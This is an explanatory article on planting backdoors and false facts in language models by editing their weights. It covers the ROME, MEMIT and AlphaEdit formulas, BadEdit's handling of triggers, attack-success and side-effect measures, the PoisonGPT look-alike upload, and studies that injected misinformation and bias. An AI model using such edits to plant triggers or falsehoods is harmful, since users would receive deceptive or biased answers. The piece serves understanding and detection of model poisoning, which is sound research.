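# Backdoors Inserted into Large Language Models by Model Editing: How They Work and What They Cost

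## How locate-and-edit methods change a model, and what a backdoor adds

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Model editing directly changes some of these weights after training, so that the model answers particular inputs differently and behaves as before on the rest. Locate-and-edit methods, one family of model editing, pick the layers that seem to store an association, such as the one between a landmark and its city, and use a formula to rewrite the weights there, with little or no training. Researchers built these methods in 2022 to correct facts and to study where models store facts. Since 2023 others have shown that the same methods can plant false facts, and since 2024 that they can plant backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger (a word, a phrase or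 a whole subject) and is meant to stay absent otherwise.

The older way to plant a backdoor is to train the model on many examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. Editing avoids most of that work. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which took about two seconds on one graphics processor to write a false fact into GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Since the attacker needs so little effort, it is more useful to measure the damage to everything else the model does, and we can infer much about where that damage will occur from ROME's formula.

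### The MLP layer as a lookup table

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors, one block after another. Every block has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer") works on each token's vector separately and adds its result to that vector. Leaving out some normalisation, the result is

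m = W σ(U h)

where h is the token's current vector. The matrix U stretches h into a longer vector, typically four times as long, σ suppresses the negative entries, and W shrinks the outcome back to the original length. The vector that enters W is the key, k = σ(Uh), and the vector that W returns is the value, v = Wk. On the lookup-table view, the key encodes what the text is about at this point and the value encodes something the model has learned about it.

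In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this view on a 16-layer model. They treated each of the 4,096 hidden units in a layer as one memory with its own key and value. For 160 randomly chosen units, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated the unit most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. The fragments often shared just a last word in the lower layers and a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers.

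The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a unit's value favoured most matched the actual next word after the unit's top fragment about 3.5% of the time. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the link is real, but a single unit seldom predicts the next word correctly by itself. A typical input activated hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every individual unit.

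ROME treats the whole matrix W as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972, instead of looking at each unit separately. If the keys are perpendicular to each other and have length one, the matrix v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … maps each key to exactly the right value, because every other term is zero when multiplied by that key. Once there are more keys than dimensions, the keys must overlap, so the matrix can only approximate the stored values, and adding a new one disturbs some of the old ones.

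Later work has kept the general picture and revised its details. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) argues that storing facts in individual neurons would use parameters inefficiently, and constructs MLP layers in which the number of stored facts grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters (as n/log n for n parameters). Because these layers are built by formula, the result shows how many facts a layer can store but not how full a trained layer is. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the layer, which seems suitably cautious. The editing formulas assume only that W is a matrix whose inputs carry usable information about the subject.

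### Writing one pair: the rank-one edit

The idea of editing a single entry comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which changed rules inside image generators by treating one of their layers as an associative memory. For a language model the problem looks like this. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys that ordinary text produces, and the columns of V₀ the values that W returns for them. The edited matrix Ŵ should return a chosen value v∗ for a chosen key k∗ and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

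minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

Write C for K₀K₀ᵀ. Since W returns V₀ for K₀, it satisfies WC = V₀K₀ᵀ. (Meng and colleagues reach the same equation by assuming that training left W at a least-squares optimum.) A vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers takes care of the constraint. Setting the derivative of

½‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk∗ − v∗)

to zero gives ŴC = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the equation for W leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and so Ŵ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Putting this back into the constraint fixes Λ, and the change to the matrix is

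Ŵ − W = (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is one column vector times one row vector, which makes this a rank-one edit. The two vectors do different jobs. For any input x, the edit adds the column v∗ − Wk∗, the gap between the wanted value and the current one, multiplied by a single number:

s(x) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

This score is 1 when x is the chosen key and 0 when x is orthogonal to C⁻¹k∗. The edit thus acts as a detector attached to a fixed response, and its immediate side effects come from other inputs with nonzero scores.

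The matrix C encodes the preservation constraint. Nobody can list every key that a model has learned to use, so Meng and colleagues estimated C, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 key vectors sampled across all tokens, not only names, as the model processed Wikipedia articles. The estimate is an uncentred covariance, which is larger in directions that ordinary keys use more heavily. It therefore protects the model's handling of very different text, such as program code, only so far as that text's keys point in the same directions as the sampled keys.

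To find k∗, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after various random openings and averages the keys at the name's last token. To find v∗, it freezes all the weights and uses gradient descent to search for a layer output vector that makes the model predict the new object. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that changing a scientist's field, for example, doesn't stop the model from treating the scientist as a person. Only the last step, writing the pair into W, uses a closed-form formula.

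### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily than the second. The new key is k∗ = (1, 1) and the wanted value is v∗ = (1, 3).

W currently returns (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2). The row vector C⁻¹k∗ is (0.25, 1), and its product with k∗ is 1.25. The change to W therefore has a top row of (0, 0) and a bottom row of (0.4, 1.6). This adds an error of 0.4 to the output for an input one unit long in the common direction, and 1.6 for one in the rare direction. If the identity matrix replaces C, the bottom row becomes (1, 1) and the edit disturbs both directions equally. Both versions return exactly (1, 3) for the new key.

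The preservation constraint has moved most of the edit into the direction that ordinary text seldom uses. When the squared errors are weighted by how much ordinary text uses each direction, they total 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2 with the true C and 4 + 1 = 5 with the identity. In general, the smallest achievable total is ‖v∗ − Wk∗‖² divided by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. For the same gap of 2, a unit key entirely in the common direction would give a total of 16, and one entirely in the rare direction would give 4. By this measure, adding an association causes less error on ordinary text when its key is unlike the keys of ordinary text.

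### Writing many pairs at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method they call MEMIT. This is a batch edit. Let K now hold the new keys and V the new values, with C standing for the old keys as before. MEMIT minimises the sum of two squared errors, one over the old pairs and one over the new. The same steps as above, without the multiplier, give

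Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W and R = V − WK is the matrix of gaps.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as balancing preservation against memorisation, but ROME treats memorisation as an equality that must hold, while MEMIT treats it as one more error to keep small. In the example above, the batch formula with a single key gives a bottom row of about (0.22, 0.89). The edit has the same direction as before but is smaller, so the output for k∗ is (1, 2.11) instead of the requested (1, 3). The scale of C cancels in the rank-one formula because C appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but in the batch formula a larger C makes the edit smaller. When Meng and colleagues raised the weight on C in MEMIT, specificity and fluency improved steadily, but the model learned the new facts less well. They also found that ROME's edits survive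 rephrasing better than MEMIT's when there are only a few, and suspect this is because of the hard equality.

MEMIT spreads each edit over several consecutive MLP layers. It first uses gradient descent, again, to find the hidden vector that the last of these layers should produce for each new fact. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest, and each closes an equal share of the remaining gap between the current vector and that target. With six layers, the first closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what is left, and the last all the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after each step because a change in one layer alters the keys that reach the layers above. In a test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, it inserted 10,000 false facts at once. The edited model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% with rephrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects that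 should not have changed, it preferred the right answer in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edit.

Later methods tried to protect the old pairs strictly. *AlphaEdit* (2024) projects the edit onto the null space of the old keys, the directions those keys do not use, where a change would leave every old pair untouched. Real keys use every direction at least a little, so in practice the method removes the parts of the edit that lie in heavily used directions and treats the other directions as unused. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes how this projection weakens the edit when the new key lies partly in a heavily used direction, as the small example also shows.

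| Formula applied to the example | Error per unit, common direction | Error per unit, rare direction | Weighted total | Second entry returned for k∗ (wanted: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one, C with 4 and 1 on its diagonal | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Rank-one, identity in place of C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Batch formula, one key | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 2.11 |
| Batch formula, common direction projected out | 0 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.89 |

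Two papers from 2026 question whether this kind of protection works as well as the algebra implies. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far AlphaEdit's changes leak into the old pairs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It found leakage that grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's, because the null space is only approximate. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that C⁻¹ itself distorts edits so that they generalise badly. This is plausible in the example, where the detector is s(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, so shifting the key in the rare direction changes the response four times as much as the same shift in the common one. An edit that relies on rarely used directions is therefore sensitive to changes in them. This could be a more serious problem for a backdoor than for a single fact, because a backdoor's trigger has to work in many different contexts.

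### Choosing the layer

The standard way to choose which W to edit is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME. The researcher runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as one asking which city a landmark is in. The first run is normal, and the researcher records every internal vector. In the second, random noise added to the subject's name makes the model stop giving the right answer. The third repeats the noisy run but puts back a single vector from the normal run, at one token and one layer. If this restores the right answer, that vector carried information the model needed.

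Across 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, in ten neighbouring layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same with attention outputs recovered 1.6. The ROME paper concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts when the model reaches the end of a name. ROME therefore edits one middle layer, and MEMIT edits a range of layers where, on average, cutting out the MLPs most weakens the recovery.

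Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce and edited each one with ROME at various layers. If tracing were a good guide, facts with a stronger trace at a given layer would be easier to overwrite there. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

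A single bad layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%, since ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The near-zero contribution of tracing is better supported. It held up under other success measures, with GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with other editing methods. Four variants of the editing task were designed to bring it closer to what tracing measures. Tracing helped most in the variant that asks the model to recover a true fact from a noisy name, where it explained about 3% more of the variance.

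Their explanation is that a model builds up an answer gradually over many layers, and a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some of them do. This is compatible with the original results, because tracing does identify a region that works well on average, even though it doesn't show where to edit a particular fact. Meng and colleagues found that MEMIT edits in late MLP layers performed considerably worse than edits in the traced range.

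Those experiments used short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, all from before 2023, but newer work mostly points the same way. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. It found that the correlation across layers between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients instead of tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), however, still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in six models.

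If an edit can override the model from many different layers, a backdoor does not have to sit where the model stores related knowledge, so a map of where facts are normally stored is weak evidence about where to look for the backdoor.

### What a backdoor needs that a fact does not

An edited fact is already conditional, since it appears when the prompt names the subject and asks about the edited property. This condition is easy to handle because the subject's name means roughly the same thing wherever it appears, so the keys it produces are similar and their average works well as k∗. The edit also naturally applies to one subject, and the usual tests of its scope check only that it does not affect similar subjects.

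A backdoor must produce the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present and preserve the model's normal behaviour on all other inputs, which make up nearly all text. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses these requirements as a training objective with one term for each, and applies the same standard to backdoors made by direct weight editing. The trigger must work wherever it appears, whether in a film review, a news item or a question about tax.

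Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, the paper that first recast backdoor planting as an editing problem, explain why the first demand breaks the one-key recipe. By the time a trigger's vector reaches the edited layer, attention has mixed in information from the words before it, so the same trigger yields very different keys in different contexts. Their remedy is to store several key-value pairs for one backdoor, each from a different triggered text, with the MEMIT formula. (Readers who go to the paper should know that it calls the edited matrix W_fc, a name the ROME paper gives to the first matrix of the MLP.)

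The worked example shows both failures. With s(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, the key (1, 1) scores 1 and gets the full response. Suppose the same trigger produces the key (1, 0.5) in another text. That key scores 0.6 and gets three-fifths of the response, which may not be enough to change what the model writes. A text without the trigger might produce (3, 0), a strong signal in the common direction and nothing in the rare one, and this also scores 0.6. Because the scores are equal, no threshold on this detector can separate the trigger in the second text from the text without it.

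The edited matrix has no threshold. Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-ROT* that a linear layer given a fraction of the key returns the same fraction of the value. If the finished model still switches cleanly between two behaviours, the sharpness must come from keys that were already well separated or from the non-linear layers above. How easy a backdoor is to store therefore depends heavily on how distinct the model's representation of the trigger already is.

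### How the attacks are measured

The first set of measures came from research on fact editing. Most of them use CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled for the ROME paper. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to rephrased prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer still has the higher probability. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrase and 75.4% on neighbourhood, where the unedited model scored 78.1%. These tests are lenient because they compare the new answer with only one alternative, so it need not be what the model would actually write.

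The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A model can score high without having a backdoor. For example, on a sentiment test in which half the reviews are negative, a model so damaged that it always answers "negative" has a 100% attack success rate for that target. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) therefore counts only triggered inputs whose correct label differs from the target, so that correct answers are not counted as successful attacks. It also requires reporting the success rate alongside measurements on clean inputs.

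Clean performance is the edited model's score on inputs without the trigger, compared with the same model's score before the edit. The earlier score is needed because a weak model can score poorly even if the edit did no harm. On classification tasks the score is accuracy, and the broken sentiment model above would get 50%. Free text often has no correct answer to score against, so Li and colleagues also compare the model's output before and after the edit, checking how similar the tokens are and whether the sentiment has shifted.

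The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears anyway. Clean accuracy can miss this behaviour, even when it is distinctive, because rare cases barely change an average. *MEGen* (2024) reports a maximum rate of 1.4% across five datasets on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chat model, with most values below 0.5%. The paper describes this as quite low, but that depends on the use. At 1.4%, a service that handles a million ordinary requests would show the planted behaviour 14,000 times. The measured rate also depends on which clean inputs the testers choose, and ordinary task data seldom contains near misses, such as words that resemble the trigger.

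Fluency is the hardest to define. The ROME paper scores it by the entropy of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The entropy is −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k), where f(k) is the share of a text's n-grams that are the n-gram k. The score is a weighted combination of the entropies for pairs and triples of tokens, with triples counting double. The pair entropy is zero for a text that repeats one token, since all its pairs are the same, and three bits for a text with eight pairs that are all different.

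The published scores for healthy text are around 620. No text is long enough to score that many bits, so the scores must include a scaling factor that the definition leaves out. They are still useful for comparison. Unedited GPT-J scored 622.4, and after MEMIT's 10,000 edits it scored 619.9. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the same facts instead lowered the score to 293.9, a level that Meng and colleagues describe as complete generation failure.

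The entropy score detects little besides repetition, so a string of random words would score very well. Some papers instead use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Random words get a high perplexity, but repetitive text can get a low one, so the two measures are best read together. Human readers also notice differences that the entropy score does not detect. In the ROME paper, 15 volunteers compared text from models edited by ROME with text from models edited by a constrained form of fine-tuning. They found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, although the two methods had almost identical entropy scores (621.9 and 621.4).

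## Fact edits without a trigger: PoisonGPT and the damage from repeated editing

### One false fact in a public repository

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they chose an account name one letter away from EleutherAI's, the group that built GPT-J. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the upload page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it did not mention the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security made the experiment public.

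This edit had no trigger apart from the question itself. Anyone who asked who first walked on the moon would get the false answer, so a tester could find the edit by asking that question. Huynh and Hardouin argued that routine testing would miss it. They ran the original and edited models on one benchmark, ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic statements about minority groups, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%.

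This evidence is thin. The article leaves out the two scores behind the difference, so a reader can't tell how well either model did. A toxicity test couldn't have caught a false answer about the moon, and the claim that other facts stayed intact rests on a sample answer. Mithril Security also had a commercial interest in showing that a rigged model can pass benchmarks, because it was promoting AICert, a tool for proving where a model came from, whose waiting list the article invites readers to join. The claim about other facts is still plausible, since edits to GPT-2 XL in ROME's own tests lowered the neighbourhood score by less than three points.

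### Misinformation and bias from single edits

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack on five open models from 2023 or 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with stating the false claim in the prompt, which changes no weights. Some of the claims were everyday misinformation, and others used rare technical terms from fields such as geology and medicine. An edit counted as a success only if the model's answer matched the false claim in meaning, a stricter test than CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities.

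When ROME was used to plant everyday claims in Llama 3 8B, the model's share of false answers rose from 1% to 90%. The share was 70% when the question was rephrased and 72% when it tested an implication of the claim, for example by using another name for the subject. For technical claims, the three figures after editing were 52%, 47% and 29%. Chen and colleagues conclude that obscure claims are harder to plant, but with ROME this held in all five models only on the implication test. On the direct question, two models, Alpaca and Vicuna, adopted technical claims more often than everyday ones.

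Stereotyped sentences were also easy to insert. On matching questions, the share of biased answers from Llama 3 8B rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 14.8% to 100% for race. (The percentages move in steps of 4 and about 3.7 points, so these tests probably used only 25 and 27 cases.)

Chen and colleagues measured the side effects by running Llama 3 8B on four benchmarks after a single edit. BoolQ has yes/no questions, Natural Questions has questions people typed into a search engine, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and NLI tests whether the model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in per cent, over five separate edits.

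| Llama 3 8B | BoolQ | Natural Questions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| One ROME edit, misinformation | 61.12 ± 0.89 | 35.24 ± 0.60 | 99.56 ± 0.15 | 84.96 ± 0.41 |
| One ROME edit, bias | 61.96 ± 1.14 | 35.88 ± 0.48 | 99.56 ± 0.15 | 85.36 ± 0.32 |
| One ROME edit, correcting an error | 59.92 ± 1.68 | 35.88 ± 0.65 | 99.44 ± 0.08 | 84.80 ± 1.10 |

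The harmful edits lowered scores by at most 1.3 points. The largest loss, 2.5 points on BoolQ, came from edits that corrected real mistakes, so a small drop is not enough to tell whether an edit was meant to harm. The GSM8K column deserves little weight because a score of 99.6% is far above what this model normally achieves, which suggests that the scoring was too lenient to detect a loss.

Chen and colleagues did find a side effect when they measured bias. They inserted one stereotyped sentence at a time and then tested the model on BBQ, a set of questions for which the unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information. Averaged over five sentences, a ROME edit about gender raised the share of biased answers about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. An edit can therefore leave knowledge and reasoning scores almost unchanged and still change the model's answers to questions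 unrelated to the inserted sentence.

### When editing breaks the model

Earlier in 2024, Gu, Xu and colleagues had reported much larger losses in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and 2 (both from 2023), and tested eight abilities, including summarising, dialogue and recognising names. With ROME, performance fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. The largest losses came from KN (knowledge neurons), which left scores near zero on every task after one edit. KN finds neurons tied to a fact and adds scaled word vectors to their weights, without ROME's preservation constraint, so this result is weak evidence of how much damage a ROME edit does.

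Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit can also make a model collapse, but only for unusual facts. They tried CounterFact edits one at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model, and counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. This happened with 77 of the edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2 7B, a small fraction of the dataset. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to zero.

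A model can collapse this way and still do well on the usual editing scores. One edited copy of GPT-2 XL had a perfect score for leaving an unrelated answer unchanged and a normal n-gram entropy of 612, yet its perplexity was 6,275. It scored 55% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, which is close to guessing. Another copy failed the unrelated-answer test but had normal perplexity and scored 71% on PIQA, the same as the unedited model.

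Perplexity was a better guide. Yang and colleagues made 23 versions of each of the three models, with perplexities from the original level to about 50,000, and found that benchmark scores generally fell as perplexity rose. They recommend perplexity as a check for drastic damage that takes little compute, rather than a precise measure of ability. Perplexity should work less well for detecting the bias found by Chen and colleagues, since a model can predict ordinary sentences normally and still give biased answers.

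To compare difficult facts with ordinary ones, Yang and colleagues next pooled the collapse cases into a set of 107 hard edits and drew 107 others at random from the rest of CounterFact. They applied each set to Llama 2 7B, one edit after another. The table gives perplexity and percentage scores.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
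| ROME, 107 ordinary edits | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT, 107 ordinary edits | 99.8 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| ROME, 107 hard edits | 119 billion | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, 107 hard edits | 68,500 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A hundred ordinary ROME edits lowered scores by about a point per task. MEMIT did much more damage, eliminating nearly all of the model's ability on Natural Questions, although Yang and colleagues describe both methods as preserving the model's capabilities on ordinary facts. But this experiment used MEMIT to edit one fact at a time instead of in batches.

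### A fault in the ROME code

The hard cases had something in common. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most had a subject that was a single common word at the very start of the prompt. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to the published code, which did not follow the published formula. ROME should use k∗, the key averaged over various openings, throughout. In two places the code used k°, the key from the bare prompt with no opening, so that the actual change was

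Ŵ − W = (v∗ − Wk°)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk°)

If the two keys are similar, this hardly matters. If they differ a lot, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the edit very large. In the worked example from the previous section, C⁻¹k∗ is (0.25, 1) and the correct denominator is 1.25. If the bare prompt produces k° = (0.4, 0), the denominator shrinks to 0.1, and the bottom row of the change becomes (7.5, 30) instead of (0.4, 1.6). The edited matrix still returns exactly (1, 3) for the bare prompt, so the edit passes the basic test of success. But it disturbs the second output about 19 times as much on ordinary inputs.

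*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also found that the two keys differ sharply in the collapse cases. This is probably because a one-word subject at the start of a prompt has no earlier text for attention to draw on, unlike the same word after an opening. Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses, but the edits in these cases then failed on bare prompts. With random text in front of the prompts, all the edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J succeeded, but only 17% of those to GPT-2 XL and 33% of those to GPT-J carried over to rephrased prompts.

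Gupta and colleagues compared the original code with their corrected version, r-ROME, on GPT-J. After 5,000 consecutive edits, the new answer ranked higher than the old one in 62% of cases with the original code and 98% with r-ROME. Even with r-ROME, however, the neighbourhood score was only 59.5%, compared with about 83% for unedited GPT-J. The fault in the original code explains why a single edit can sometimes cause sudden collapse, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual decline remains after the correction.

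### Why the cost grows with the number of edits

The formula for a single edit shows why. Each edit adds its gap vector g multiplied by the score s(x), so after n edits the total change to the layer's output for an input x is

g₁s₁(x) + g₂s₂(x) + … + gₙsₙ(x)

For illustration, suppose that every gap has length 1 and that ordinary text produces scores of about 0.01 in size. One edit then shifts the output for ordinary text by 0.01, which the later layers can easily absorb. If 10,000 edits push in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is as large as the response each edit should give to its own subject. If they all push the same way, the total is 100.

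When edits are made in sequence, the preservation constraint compares the new matrix with the current one, which includes errors from earlier edits, so nothing pulls the outputs back to those of the original model. ROME also has no term that protects facts written by earlier edits. Gu and colleagues found that after one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the edited matrix's entries had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size. After 15 edits, 73% had changed by that much, and the summed absolute change was seven times as large as after one.

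Later edits can also do more harm than earlier ones. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) links this to the condition number of the edited weight matrix, which is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix can stretch a vector. After a few edits this ratio was still small and each new edit disturbed the model only slightly, but the disturbance grew as the ratio did. With a method that restrains the ratio's growth, Llama 2 7B kept benchmark scores close to those of the unedited model after 100 MEMIT edits.

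Many of the changes in an edit also seem unnecessary. Gu and colleagues kept only the 40% of entries in each edit that changed most relative to the original weights, and set the rest to zero. The edits retained over 94% of their success, and the model's performance fell less on most of the other tasks.

### AlphaEdit and its limits

*AlphaEdit* tackles both the drift and the overwriting of earlier edits. Let P be the matrix for its projection onto the unused directions, and let Kₚ hold the keys of all previous edits. For new keys K and values V, the method chooses Δ to minimise

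‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term stores the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third penalises any effect on earlier edits. The third term is so simple because W already returns the right values for Kₚ, so the only possible error comes from the new change. There is no term for ordinary text because the projection is supposed to protect it already. With R = V − WK as before, the solution is

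ΔP = R KᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the original tests, Llama 3 8B received 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. It then preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its scores on six general tasks remained stable through 3,000 edits. The neighbourhood score still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Similar subjects produce similar keys, so an edit to one subject partly affects its neighbours, however well the projection protects the sampled text.

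*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the model preferred the new answer. The test compares two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
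| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits fill up the unused directions at around 5,000 edits. The table alone is weak support for this, because four quite different models all fell to within about a point of each other, and GPT-J then recovered almost completely, which should not happen once the matrix is full. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real. The general benchmarks are more convincing. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ started above 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1), dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also declined sharply at about the same point.

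In the reproduction, the edited models often generated incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when their probability-based scores matched the original paper's. A fault in the text-generation code explained part of this, but after Suresh and Hariharan worked around it, only the unedited models generated coherent text again. They could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the editing or from the rest of the code.

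The method also does not transfer to every model design. Its success rate was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B, but about 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the token's vector. Suresh and Hariharan think this breaks the formula, which assumes that a change in the layer's output reaches the rest of the model unaltered.

### Tests that overstate success

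The reported success rates may be too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct a model's wrong answers, then scored the edited model as in ordinary question answering. For single edits to Llama 2 7B Chat, the average success rate over six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Two methods that store edits outside the original weights lowered the average, scoring 1% and 22%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

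Two testing practices account for most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each next prediction, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The second is cutting off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. On Llama 3 8B, ROME succeeded in 95.4% of cases with the cutoff, but in 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, went off topic or contradicted themselves.

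This matters for planted falsehoods too, because a false answer followed by repetition or a contradiction is less likely to convince anyone. Chen and colleagues avoided some of the problem by judging the meaning of whole answers. Huynh and Hardouin did not report a success rate.

Repeated editing did far worse under these conditions. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. Their scores on unrelated questions were also close to zero. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, so the coding fault cannot explain ROME's low scores. MEMIT did best when it was given all 1,000 edits in a single batch, as it was designed to be used, but it still succeeded in fewer than 30% of cases.

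### Fine-tuning one part of the model

Fine-tuning was the weak baseline in most of these comparisons. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that editing researchers had been using it badly, training the model on one fact until it was learned and then moving on to the next without returning. In a test with 1,000 facts on Llama 3 8B Instruct, this procedure succeeded on 96% of the last fifth of the facts but only 51% of the first fifth. When training instead went through the whole set several times, as in normal fine-tuning, the success rate was at least 97% for every fifth.

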